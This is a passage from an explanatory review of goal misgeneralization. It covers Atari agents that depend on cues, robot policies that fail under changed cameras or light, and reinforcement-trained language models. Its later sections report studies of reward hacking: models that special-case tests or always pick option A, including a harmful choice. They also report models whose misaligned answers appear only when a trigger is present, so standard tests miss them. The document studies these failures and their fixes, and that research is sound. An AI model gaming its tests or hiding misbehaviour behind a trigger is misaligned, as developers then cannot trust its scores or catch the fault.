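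Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tried the same version on six kinds of agent. C51, i-DQN and M-DQN are variants of DQN, while IMPALA learns from many copies of the game running in parallel. All the agents in this table had trained only on ordinary Pong:

| Player | Ordinary Pong | Lazy opponent |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, *HackAtari* | 16.0 | −12.6 |
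| PPO, Blüml and colleagues | 18 | −15 |
| DQN | 19 | −15 |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 |
| C51 | 5 | −13 |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 |
| Human volunteers, *HackAtari* | −13.7 | −12.2 |

Every agent except IMPALA went from winning to losing badly, though they kept some of their skill. A score of −12.6 means winning about 8 points for every 21 lost, whereas random play scored −20.1 against the lazy opponent, or about 1 point for every 21. The human volunteers did no better than the PPO agent, but the change didn't hurt their score as it did the agent's.

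IMPALA's drop from 9 to 6 is small enough to be due to chance. Blüml and colleagues think its training method may explain its robustness, though IMPALA may also have used a different network from the other agents. Its lower score in ordinary Pong doesn't explain the difference, because C51 scored even lower there and still collapsed. So reliance on the opponent's paddle is common in these agents, but training doesn't always produce it.

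### Playing without seeing the opponent

Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues repaired their agents by removing the opponent from the list of objects and training on the rest. The new agents scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, against 17.2 for agents that could see the opponent and 16.4 for agents that worked from images. These differences are within the variation between runs, so removing the opponent did not measurably reduce the agents' skill. They could win without seeing the opponent by hitting steep shots that it had trouble reaching.

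The repaired agents also played well when the opponent was invisible. This is a weak test, because the opponent was already missing from their input. The score in ordinary Pong is more informative, since it shows that the agents had never needed the cue.

Another repair gave agents an extra reward for keeping their paddle level with the ball, and they learned to play without relying on the opponent. Training against the lazy opponent also works, at least in that version of the game. PPO agents trained this way in *HackAtari* scored 18.1 there, so the altered game isn't too hard for them.

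As in CoinRun, these repairs depended on someone knowing what the cue was. Removing the cue also wouldn't help the agent that follows a guide. A Pong player can ignore its opponent's position and still win, but the guided agent needs its guide whenever the guide is right, so it has to learn when to stop following it.

### Easier games and lower scores

Blüml and colleagues tested agents on altered versions of 17 Atari games to find out whether Pong was an isolated case. They mostly chose changes that should make a game easier or leave its difficulty the same. They reason that a drop in score on a harder game may only reflect the added difficulty, whereas a drop on an easier one suggests that the agent had learned to play in the wrong way.

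The agents' scores fell in most of the altered games. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road. When the researchers stopped all the cars, DQN's score fell from 27 to 0 and PPO's from 31 to about 8. In Boxing, PPO's score fell from 99 to −1 when the researchers turned the agent's own boxer red. Even IMPALA lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games that the researchers also tested on people.

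More than a hundred people each played one of those 15 games. They practised for 10 to 15 minutes, played the original for another 15, and then played the altered version for 15. Their average score was higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in two. In one of those two, Ms. Pac-Man, the new maze may not have been any easier. The comparison somewhat favours people, because they always played the altered version last and could keep learning as they played, while the agents' training was over. Even so, a little extra practice seems unlikely to explain a gap as large as the one in Freeway.

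Agents that received a list of objects coped well with colour changes. Those that used decision trees lost less than 30% of their score in 9 of the 15 games. But most gameplay changes still caused large drops, so a better description of the screen solved only part of the problem.

A low score in an easier game can also have other causes. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo has to climb to her captive joey while monkeys attack her. Without the monkeys and their coconuts, PPO's score fell from 13,525 to 0. Punching monkeys earns more in the original game than rescuing the joey, so the reward had encouraged agents to stay at the bottom and fight. If the designers wanted a rescue, the reward was misspecified.

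The safe version of Kangaroo is also hard to learn by trial and error. PPO agents in *HackAtari* that trained on it from the start also scored 0, while human players averaged 12,200. Without monkeys to punch, an untrained agent probably has to climb a long way before it earns any points. A score of 0 therefore shows that the agent can't climb to the joey, but not that it was following a misleading cue.

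### A wrong goal or a lost skill?

The agent that followed the anti-expert was clearly pursuing a goal. It got past obstacles, visited the spheres in the bot's order, and could repeat a wrong route after the bot had gone. An agent whose goal was to follow its partner's route would do all of this and would also score very low. Goal misgeneralization is therefore a good description of this case, although it is still unclear whether the agent could have learned the intended task quickly.

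The evidence that agents learned a wrong goal is weaker in Pong. When the opponent is invisible, the agents play at chance level, and nothing in the published results suggests that they are pursuing a different goal. This looks like a capability failure caused by losing a cue they depended on.

The lazy opponent is a better test because the agent can still see the paddle and follow it. An agent whose goal was to stay level with its opponent would stop at the height of the motionless paddle and let the ball go past. But the agent might instead be trying to return the ball and using the paddle to judge where the ball is, as Blüml and colleagues describe it. It would then have the right goal but unreliable information about the ball. Another possibility is that its movements have become erratic.

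The scores aren't enough to tell which of these possibilities is correct. In the sphere game, a score far below random play was a sign that the agent was competently pursuing the wrong goal. In Pong, random play loses by about 20 points out of a possible 21, so even an agent that competently pursued the wrong goal could hardly score lower.

The decision trees are some evidence that the agents that use them consistently follow the opponent's paddle. For the agents that work from images, researchers could record the heights of both paddles and the ball during games against the lazy opponent. If the agent's paddle kept stopping level with the opponent's while the ball went elsewhere, the agent would be following the paddle competently, and "capability failure" would describe its behavior poorly. The recordings still wouldn't show whether its goal was to match the paddle or it had the ball's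 position wrong.

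## Robots under changed light, camera and background

Robot arms are the closest real counterpart to the strawberry robot, but most of them learn differently from the game players. Many current robot policies learn by *imitation*. A person or a planning program operates the robot many times, and training adjusts a network until it outputs the same movements for the same camera images. Some policies are then trained further with reinforcement learning. Much recent research concerns *vision-language-action models*, large networks that take camera images and a written instruction and output arm movements. Developers still train them mostly by imitation, according to *On-the-Fly VLA Adaptation via Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

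A robot can learn a stand-in cue through either imitation or reinforcement learning. If the bucket is the brightest object in every demonstration, a policy that aims at the brightest object reproduces the demonstrated throws as accurately as one that aims at the bucket. In reinforcement learning, the two policies earn the same reward if the bucket is always the brightest object during training. With either method, training includes evening conditions only if someone arranges for them. Because imitation involves no reward, it fits the definition of goal misgeneralization by Shah and colleagues but not the one by Langosco and colleagues.

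### A million episodes, one laboratory at a time

Open X-Embodiment is a public collection of more than a million robot episodes that many laboratories recorded independently. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) examined 27 of its sub-datasets in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*. Each covers a narrow range of scenes and camera positions, and most contain fewer than ten tasks. Of about 182,000 tasks, only 165 occur in more than one sub-dataset. An image's appearance therefore nearly identifies the laboratory that recorded it, which narrows down the task.

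Xing and colleagues took three policies trained on the collection and tested them in a simulator that imitates scenes from two of these laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task that occurs only in the other laboratory's data.

To measure how closely the task and the surroundings go together, the researchers use normalised mutual information:

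Ī = 2 × I(u, v) / [H(u) + H(v)].

Here u is something that matters for the task, such as the object's position, and v is something that doesn't, such as the camera's position. H is the uncertainty about each one, in bits, and I is how much knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other. Ī is 0 if u and v are unrelated and 1 if each determines the other.

For two equally large sub-datasets that share no object or camera positions, this becomes Ī = 4 / (C + 4), where C is the uncertainty about u and v within each sub-dataset, summed over both. If each sub-dataset has one object position and one camera position, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally common object positions and four equally common camera positions, C is 8 and Ī falls to about 0.33.

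But I(u, v) is 1 bit in both cases, because the policy can still tell from the camera position which sub-dataset an episode came from. More variety makes that bit a smaller share of what the policy has to learn, but removing it requires overlap between the sub-datasets. Xing and colleagues also derive an upper limit on Ī that reaches 0 when the sub-datasets share all their object and camera positions. This limit is too optimistic, because it also matters how often each sub-dataset uses them. Suppose one laboratory uses the left camera in 90% of its episodes and, independently, handles bananas in 90%, while another does each in only 10%. In the pooled data, a picture from the left camera goes with a banana 82% of the time, although both laboratories use both cameras and handle bananas.

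The researchers then deliberately built such datasets in LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks. Half of the training data paired one range of camera angles with certain bowl positions, and the other half paired a different range with other positions. They swapped the pairings in the tests. When the two ranges were narrow and far apart, the policies never succeeded. Widening the ranges or moving them closer together led to some successes, even for π0, a vision-language-action model that had already trained on large robot datasets. As the data improved, the policies stopped doing the wrong task before they learned to complete the right one.

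Variety can also make the problem worse if it is correlated with the task. When Xing and colleagues raised the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position, one model's success rate dropped to zero. In a sub-dataset of real data from Berkeley, people moving about changed the background, and these changes happened to coincide with changes of task. In another, the lighting changed occasionally but independently of the task, so a policy could not use it to tell what to do.

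### Two bags and two cameras

For a test on a real arm, Xing and colleagues recorded 20 demonstrations of placing a tissue bag on a plate, all from a left-hand camera, and 20 of placing a snack bag there, all from a right-hand camera. Both bags lay on the table every time. After fine-tuning π0 on these demonstrations, they instructed the policy to place each bag while giving it the camera view used in the other bag's demonstrations.

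People watched videos of the trials and scored each one. An attempt to take the wrong bag scored 1, an unclear movement 0.5, and an attempt to take the right bag 0, whether or not it succeeded.

| Training data | Average score for taking the wrong bag | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original demonstrations | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third object added, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

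Adding the third object completely stopped the robot from going for the wrong bag, although each of the original bags still appeared as the target from only one side. The camera position alone no longer identified the task, so the robot had to use the instruction. It still failed in a quarter of the trials for other reasons.

With only ten trials per condition, the difference between 75% and 55% could be due to luck, though the improvement over 20% is too large for that. Adding the third object also gave the policy more demonstrations, which may have helped in other ways. In another experiment, the researchers cut objects out of the training images and pasted them into each other's scenes, which also made the arm follow the instruction more often.

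### How much light matters

LIBERO's own tests hardly differ from its training tasks, so a policy can score well by memorising them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one factor at a time and tested ten models, several of them variants of an open model called OpenVLA. Averaging their results gives the following drops in success rate, in percentage points:

| What changed | Average of ten models | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT |
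|---|---|---|---|
| Camera position | 62 | 75 | 37 |
| Robot's starting pose | 60 | 72 | 60 |
| Image noise | 40 | 57 | 20 |
| Object layout | 30 | 45 | 20 |
| Light | 30 | 72 | 11 |
| Wording of the instruction | 25 | 50 | 16 |
| Background | 23 | 51 | 5 |

On average, changing the light had about half the effect of changing the camera position or the starting pose. The effect of light varied widely between models, from 6 points for the least affected to 72 for OpenVLA.

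A second camera on the robot's wrist explains much of this range. OpenVLA-OFT, a later version of OpenVLA with a wrist camera, lost 11 points under changed light, while a variant without that camera lost 27. Changes in the room's light affect the wrist camera's picture less because the camera is so close to the object. Fei and colleagues also replaced the outside camera's picture with a black image. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of runs, but success fell to nearly zero when both cameras were blacked out.

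Most newer models handle light well but still struggle with a moved camera. *LIBERO-Plus* also provides a final benchmark of 10,030 altered tasks, and several papers from 2026 report results on it for models trained only on the original tasks. *RoboSeed* (2026) tests a model called ABot-M0, while *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026), *PLaW-VLA* (2026) and *Leap-VLA* (2026) each introduce a model of their own. The table gives success rates in per cent:

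| Model | Light | Background | Camera | Starting pose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, from Fei and colleagues | 88.7 | 93.3 | 56.4 | 31.9 |
| *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* | 98.3 | 93.3 | 69.7 | 66.0 |
| ABot-M0, from *RoboSeed* | 94.9 | 94.1 | 65.7 | 60.8 |
| *PLaW-VLA* | 93.1 | 93.6 | 41.5 | 73.5 |
| *Leap-VLA* | 53.5 | 55.6 | 77.2 | 68.4 |

ABot-M0 succeeds in 96.75% of the unaltered tasks. Its success rate falls by about 2 percentage points when the light changes and about 31 when the camera changes. Changes in starting pose may be the next problem to become less serious. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) reaches 96.2% with altered starting poses, close to its 98.2% on unaltered tasks, but only 60.9% with altered cameras.

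*Leap-VLA* is a clear exception, since its model does worst under changed light and best among these five with a moved camera. The paper attributes this to a policy that relies on geometry and motion but is overfitted to the colours and brightness of its training images. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) describes policies as usually more sensitive to camera position than to light, but this depends on the model. Differences in how each paper ran its tests may also matter. *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), a newer benchmark, reduces this problem by running every policy with the same test software and measuring how far each falls from its own score in unaltered scenes.

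Changes in lighting can still seriously impair physical robots. In one set of trials in *Breaking the Vision-Action Shortcut* (2026), a baseline policy succeeded 53.3% of the time under changed lighting and 30.0% with a changed camera set-up. In another set, it succeeded 30.0% of the time under changed lighting, and a new training method raised this to 90.0%.

None of these figures measures the kind of failure that happened at the streetlight. The light tests in *LIBERO-Plus* change the light's colour and direction, the highlights on objects, and the shadows, but they don't add a second gleaming object that could draw the robot away from the target. The light in the original demonstrations doesn't single out the correct object, so a policy had little reason to learn "go to the bright thing". A low score under changed light mainly shows that the robot can't see well enough in unfamiliar conditions,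 which is more like the jammed arm than the strawberries thrown at the lamp.

### Practice in scenes that keep changing

In the mazes, *domain randomization* meant drawing levels at random, but for robots it means varying the simulator's appearance during training, such as its textures, colours, lamps and camera positions. Alexander's engineers did much the same when they varied the lighting.

Fei and colleagues applied this idea to a version of OpenVLA-OFT. They generated more than 20,000 successful episodes in varied simulated scenes and trained the model further on them. Its success rate with altered cameras rose from 55.6% to 92.8%, and its overall rate from 67.9% to about 80%. Its rate under changed light was already high and rose only from 92.7% to 94.9%. With altered starting poses, its rate rose from 21.7% to only 30.3%.

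The gain under camera changes is impressive, but the researchers produced the training scenes with the same automated system as the tests. The result therefore shows that training on these scenes helps with the kinds of change the system can produce, but not whether it helps with other kinds or on a physical robot. Regret-based training has the same limit.

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning, in which a robot learns by trying things out, with imitation, in which it copies demonstrations. In the task, a simulated arm puts an object on a plate. Both methods started from OpenVLA. For imitation, they used 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, after finding that more made little difference. For reinforcement learning, they first gave the model 140 demonstrations and then trained it with PPO, with a reward of 0.1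 for grasping and holding the correct object and 1 for placing it. Training used 16 table appearances and also varied the objects and their positions.

| Test | Success after imitation | Success after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Training conditions | 78.1% | 93.8% |
| New table appearances | 71.9% | 84.4% |
| Strong changing texture over the objects and arm | 55.7% | 63.0% |
| Strong changing texture over the whole image | 50.5% | 66.7% |
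| New starting pose of the robot | 33.9% | 79.7% |
| Object moved during the episode | 28.6% | 74.5% |

The policy trained with reinforcement learning had the higher success rate in every row, but it already did under training conditions. With new tables, the imitating policy lost 8% of its original success rate and the reinforcement learning policy lost 10%. With new starting poses, the imitating policy lost 57% and the reinforcement learning policy lost 15%.

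Liu and colleagues suggest that neither method makes a policy robust to visual changes beyond those varied in training. This makes sense because nothing the robot does with its arm while practising changes the look of the table. It does drop things and approach them from odd angles, so it learns to recover from unfamiliar positions.

Their comparison didn't include lighting, but *What to Ignore, What to React* (2026) varied it, along with table texture, target pose and clutter, in tests of models fine-tuned with PPO. OpenVLA succeeded in 77.9% of these tests on average, and adding training objectives for visual robustness raised this to 87.0%. For π0.5, the successor to π0, the average rose from 46.3% to 62.9%. These gains suggest that the training objective matters as well as the range of scenes, although the averages don't show how much the models improved under changed lighting alone.

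### Missing the object or taking the wrong one

A success rate does not distinguish a robot that fumbles from one that neatly delivers the wrong thing, although only the second resembles the robot under the streetlight.

Some failures are hard to assign to either kind. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) moved objects away from their usual places. Success fell to zero for OpenVLA and π0 once the shift exceeded 0.2 simulator distance units, and for π0.5 at somewhat more than 0.4. The arm kept reaching for the old location. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the arm closed its gripper on empty air where the bottle usually stood. The arm may have learned to prefer a place, like the mouse that went to the corner. It may instead have been replaying a memorised movement, which would hardly count as pursuing anything.

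*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026) describes a policy that selected the wrong object and then tracked it when it moved. The policy was still using its camera to guide the arm, not just replaying a movement, so it had kept the skill but applied it to the wrong target. This is the closest match to the strawberry story among these robot experiments, although the mistake involved an instruction rather than a bright light.

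Robots can make this kind of mistake consistently. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) reports tests in which OpenVLA-OFT received the instruction for a different task that was possible in the same scene. The model still completed the scene's usual task in 96.0% of runs. The original OpenVLA did so in only 2.0%, which shows that its behaviour depended on the instruction, but doesn't show that it carried out the new task. Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce in scenes where the trained task was to pick up alphabet soup. Success dropped to nearly zero, and the models tended to go for the soup.

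The training data may explain this. Most of LIBERO's task collections assign one task to each layout, so the scene alone determines what to do. In the collection where several tasks share a scene, policies follow an instruction for another of those tasks, according to earlier experiments discussed in *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* (2026). The presence of the familiar object also matters. In *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), policies acted on the instructed object 39.0% of the time on average, and 64.4% of the time in a set of tests designed to reduce distraction from the familiar object.

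Wrong targets also seem common in ordinary use. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) classifies the failures of OpenVLA-OFT and π0.5 on 90 simulated tasks. For each model, 72% of the instructions that led to a failure involved a misread position or a wrong object. For example, a policy asked for "the middle bowl" took the bowl in the middle of the image instead of the middle one in the row. In another 22% or 23%, depending on the model, the arm reached the right target but moved it too far or pushed too hard. These are shares of instructions, not of failed runs, and one person did all the labelling.

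Few studies still record which wrong target a robot goes for. *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act* notes that earlier studies with missing or garbled instructions generally reported success rates on the assigned task. Xie and Alanwar are an exception. They checked the goal conditions of every task in the scene to see which one the robot had completed. The results for light, background and camera in *LIBERO-Plus* and the later papers that use it are also success rates. Most studies that do record wrong targets changed the instruction or, like Xing and colleagues, the camera and background.

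A small change to the two-bag experiment would test the strawberry story directly. In every demonstration, a lamp would shine on the bag named in the instruction, and in the test it would shine on the other bag. Xing and colleagues' existing scoring would then show whether the robot fumbles in the new light or takes the bag under the lamp.

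## Language models trained by reinforcement learning: cue or faulty reward?

When a robot takes the wrong bag, the instruction shows which bag it should have taken. With language models, it is often unclear what training rewarded, so it is hard to tell whether a bad answer comes from a misleading cue or a faulty reward.

A language model first learns to predict text. Developers next fine-tune it, usually first on examples of good answers and then by reinforcement learning. The model is the agent, the words it writes are its actions, and the reward typically comes once the answer is complete. For open-ended requests, the reward often comes from a reward model like the one in the cheese maze, but trained on human raters' preferences instead of GPT-4's. For mathematics and programming, an automatic check can supply the reward by comparing the final answer with the known one or running the program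 on test cases.

Each training method can lead a model to learn a cue in place of the goal. If the best answers in training all had the same layout, the model could learn to produce that layout. If the opinions users stated in training were always right, it could learn to agree with users. A model that writes programs could learn to pass the tests, because the programs that passed in training were also the ones that worked.

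This last cue is harder to deal with than the right end of a CoinRun level, because the reward measures whether the program passes the tests. When the coin was moved during training, an agent that ran past it lost reward. But a program that doesn't work can pass the tests only if they have a gap, and the agent is then rewarded for following the cue. More training on such problems would make this worse unless someone also improved the tests.

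Researchers call it *reward hacking* when a model passes a check without doing the task, for example by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. The term covers this behaviour whatever its cause. The model may hack because hacks earned reward in training, which is reward misspecification, or because of something it learned under a correct reward.

### Two candidates from 2022

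*Goal Misgeneralization* discusses two language models, and neither is a clear case of a cue learned under a correct reward. One is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to make it helpful, truthful and harmless. The original GPT-3 only produced more questions when asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT gave advice, such as switching bar codes and bribing an employee.

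Shah and colleagues suspected that InstructGPT had been fine-tuned mostly on innocuous questions. In that case, "give an informative answer" would have earned the same reward as "give an informative answer if it does no harm". But OpenAI had told the raters to put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness during training. If the raters would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the reward was at fault. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that raters had disagreed about such answers, which would have made the rewards noisy. Shah and colleagues left open whether the reward was faulty.

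In CoinRun, anyone can check that the game awards 10 points for the coin. InstructGPT's reward is harder to check because it came from a network that had generalised from many people's comparisons of responses. If raters split evenly between giving advice and refusing, that network should learn to score the two about equally, and there is hardly a correct reward to compare its scores with.

One could run the reward model on the shoplifting answer and on a refusal to see which scores higher, but this might not settle whether InstructGPT learned a cue or followed a faulty reward. The raters could have judged every comparison correctly while the reward model learned to reward "informative" answers in place of the ones the raters preferred. InstructGPT would then have followed a faulty reward, but the reward would have been faulty because the reward model had itself learned a cue.

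The other model is DeepMind's Gopher, and its example involves no reinforcement learning. Its prompt contained ten sample dialogues in which the computer asks the user for the values of two unknowns and then evaluates an expression. Gopher then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. But when the expression was 6 + 2, it produced the question "What's 6?" before giving the answer, although the prompt contained an instruction to give the value once all variables were known.

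A question came before the answer in all ten dialogues, and Gopher evidently picked up that pattern. The cue is easier to identify than InstructGPT's because the dialogues are few and correct. However, Gopher only read them, and no reward changed its network. This case shows that a language model can pick up a misleading cue from correct material, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning would have the same effect.

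### When the answer is always A

Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026) built a closer counterpart to CoinRun in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*. They turned school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and always put the correct answer at option A. The reward depended on choosing the correct option and following the required format. Every reward was therefore correct, but a model could earn just as much by always choosing A.

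The researchers trained ten models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, using a method related to PPO that compares several answers to the same question. They then tested the models on 135 new problems with the correct answer in random positions. For comparison, they trained the same models on the same questions with the options shuffled.

After training with shuffled options, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters got about 67% of the test problems right and chose A 33% of the time. After training with the answer always at A, it got 26% right and chose A 99% of the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy fell from 82% to 31%. The larger Qwen models mostly kept solving the problems, so models don't always learn a cue in place of the task, even when the cue is perfect in training.

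Many of the failing models could still do the mathematics. One problem asked how much more one juice box costs than another. The model worked out the correct difference, 2 dollars, which was option D, and then chose A. Mishra and colleagues measured how often this happened in two ways. An AI judge assessed whether the reasoning supported the right solution, and a stricter check compared the last number in the reasoning with the correct one. The table gives the share of all test problems with correct reasoning and a wrong choice:

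| Model | Judge, options shuffled in training | Judge, answer always at A | Number check, answer always at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 11.4% | 42.7% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 5.7% | 65.9% | 19.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 2.5% | 5.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 29.1% | 15.6% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 31.1% | 26.9% | 9.9% |

The two measures disagree widely for the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The judge's rate is also high for the small Gemma model after shuffled training, when there was no position cue to learn, so the judge probably accepts some faulty reasoning. But the rate from the number check alone still rises clearly in three of these models, from 0.5% or less after shuffled training.

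The order of training may explain part of the mismatch between the models' reasoning and their choices. The models gave only a letter in the first stage, a letter followed by reasoning in the second, and reasoning followed by a letter in the third. Written reasoning therefore could not help them choose until the third stage. A small model can learn to answer A more easily than it can learn to solve problems without writing anything down. The habit may have formed early and persisted after the format changed, much as the maze agents of Brown and Young kept values from their first stage of training. A run that used the final format from the start would test this.

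The habit also spread to other subjects. On 50 exam questions in subjects such as biology and management, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model chose A 72% to 80% of the time, compared with 24% to 32% after shuffled training. When asked to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work, it chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A, and never when it was option B. The first result alone might have looked like evidence of murderous values. This was a single question, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

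Mishra and colleagues call the failure goal misgeneralization. That fits the definition by Shah and colleagues, at least for models that could still work out the answers. It fits the definition by Langosco and colleagues less well, because always choosing A is the behavior of a very simple device. The model keeps its skill at mathematics but doesn't use it to pursue the wrong target, whereas the CoinRun agent does use its skill at jumping that way.

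Another 200 training steps with shuffled options corrected some models but not others. Two of the three runs of the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model still chose A on about 84% of the exam questions, and the model still chose killing in 70% of samples when killing was option A. Unlike the CoinRun agents that trained with some moved coins from the start, these models were trained on questions that separated the letter A from the correct answer only after they had learned to choose A. A developer who checked only the mathematics scores could conclude too early that the extra training had corrected the model.

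### Selecting among policies a model already has

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse at questions that training leaves out, by changing which of its existing behaviours it shows. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) deliberately set this up by fine-tuning a small Gemma model to answer multiple-choice questions as one of two characters. Alice answers correctly when the question is labelled "Distribution: A" and refuses when it is labelled "Distribution: B". Bob does the reverse. After fine-tuning, the model answered as each character about half the time.

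The researchers then trained the model by reinforcement learning on questions with label A, and rewarded only correct answers. It came to answer as Alice practically every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% with label A and fell from 40% to zero with label B, although the questions themselves were the same. Training with label B instead had the opposite effect. The model had kept its ability, since 63% is close to the 65.1% it scored before this training.

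Barzdukas and colleagues also analyse an idealised version. Suppose a model is a mixture of fixed policies. Policy i has weight w_i and earns an average reward r_i in training, so the mixture earns R = Σ w_i r_i. The weights depend on adjustable numbers η_i (eta):

w_i = e^η_i / Σ e^η_j.

Training that climbs the slope of R changes each η_i at the rate w_i (r_i − R). Policies that earn less than the best one eventually disappear. If policies i and j tie for the best reward, r*, the logarithm of w_i / w_j grows at the rate

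(w_i − w_j)(r* − R).

This rate is positive if policy i starts out more common. Suppose 40% of a model's answers follow a cue, 20% come from solving the task, and 40% are useless. The first two kinds always earn 1 and the useless ones earn 0, so R is 0.6. The rate is then 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08, so a correct reward can widen the cue's initial lead even though solving the task earns just as much.

A real network doesn't contain a list of fixed policies, so the formula is at best a rough guide to how one behaves. The experiment is also artificial, as Barzdukas and colleagues stress, because they built in the bad behaviour beforehand. It shows that a correct reward can bring out such behaviour once it is there, but not how ordinary training would create it.

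In another version, the labels were years. Training on tasks from 2025 improved the model's work on those tasks but left it underperforming on tasks from 2026 and 2027. Further training on tasks from 2026 fixed the problem for that year but not for 2027. A developer who retrained such a model on each year's failures would still have a model that underperformed on the next year's tasks.

### Honest programs and dishonest reasoning

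A model can also hack more after training only on honest answers. In *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*, GPT-4o-mini wrote short programs. Each problem came with tests, one of which was wrong. A program could pass every test only by treating the wrong test's input as a special case, which the experimenters counted as a hack.

The experimenters first told the model to pass the tests even if it had to special-case its solution, and it hacked 28% of the time. They then had the model attempt each problem ten times, discarded the hacks, and fine-tuned it on the 146 remaining answers, leaving out the instruction that had encouraged hacking. On new problems of the same kind, the model hacked more often than before. When the experimenters kept the instruction during fine-tuning, the model hacked less often.

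The likely cause is the reasoning that came before the honest programs. Half of it mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. Fine-tuning made the model more likely to reason this way without encouragement, and in new answers the reasoning sometimes led to a hack. Turner, who suggested the experiment, takes this as evidence that training reinforces the thinking behind an answer as well as the answer.

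One rival explanation is that the filter missed some hacks. The experimenters filtered the answers with an AI judge, but they also read many of them and removed two or three hacks that the judge had missed. They had seen the same effect earlier in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge.

The answers may also have carried hidden traces of the original instruction that only the same model could pick up. To test this, the researchers trained other models on GPT-4o-mini's answers. Hacking rose in GPT-4o and fell in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already hacked a lot. But every model still hacked more than it did after training with the instruction left in, so hidden traces can't be the whole explanation. Several readers proposed training on the programs alone, without the reasoning, which would be a more direct test.

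The post distinguishes this result from goal misgeneralization, because the test problems were of the same kind as the training problems. It doesn't fit reward misspecification either, since every program in the training set was honest. The experimenters used supervised fine-tuning on selected answers, which resembles reinforcement learning in that it keeps only approved outputs. They say their exact procedure is almost certainly not why leading models hack. But they worry that any training that makes a model think more about hacking might have a similar effect, however well the reward detects actual hacks.

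### Asking for the behaviour during training

That experiment removed an instruction to hack from the training prompts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, instead added an instruction asking for the unwanted behaviour during training, then left it out when they used the model. If the instruction already accounts for the behaviour, fine-tuning is less likely to make it the model's default.

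They tried this by supervised fine-tuning. Some of their training sets had correct answers and a misleading cue, while another contained bad answers:

| Training examples | Fault | Instruction added in training |
|---|---|---|
| Restaurant reviews, with high ratings whenever the review mentions ambiance | Misleading cue | Rate reviews that mention ambiance higher |
| Mathematics problems in which the user's proposed solution is always right | Misleading cue | Behave as if the solution is correct |
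| Programs that work only for the test shown | Bad answers | Write code that passes only that test |

In the tests with restaurant reviews, mentions of ambiance were associated with low ratings instead of high ones. The best instruction restored most of the accuracy lost because of the cue. In the mathematics problems, most instructions of this kind made the model less likely to agree with a wrong solution, but they usually also made its own answers slightly less accurate. In the programming tests, with two of the four instructions, the model wrote correct solutions more often than before fine-tuning, even though every training example was a hack.

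The method helps in both situations, so its success in a particular model doesn't show which fault the training had. Using it also requires knowing what the unwanted behaviour is. Instructions that named a different feature of the reviews, such as food, did much worse. Replacing "Behave as if" with "Respond as if" in the mathematics problems also made the instruction much less effective.

*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports a similar benefit from inoculation prompts in a case where the reward was clearly at fault. Models that learned to reward hack also became more misaligned on other tests, but with inoculation prompts they scored about the same on those tests as models that had never learned to hack. The researchers also trained a model on synthetic documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour. The model professed this belief even in a debate, but the documents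 did not protect it against misalignment the way the prompts did.

### Bad behaviour that waits for its cue

A fix of this kind may also leave the behaviour in place but make it depend on a cue. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, fine-tuned models on narrow kinds of bad behaviour. Such training can make a model behave badly in unrelated conversations. In one data set, a recipe contained poison if and only if it contained fish. After training on a mixture with 20% poisonous fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip instead of a road trip.

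The same pattern appeared with insecure code. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time in the standard test, even when insecure code made up 90% of its training examples. But with only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% when the prompt asked for the answer as a Python string, a format that resembled the training examples.

These models were trained on deliberately bad answers and learned to behave badly when the cue was present, so they did not learn a wrong goal from a correct reward. The result still matters for testing, because a model can pass a long series of tests that happen not to contain the cue. Further training on 10,000 examples of good behaviour reduced the rate of bad behaviour in the coding format to 0.41%, still about ten times the rate without the format.

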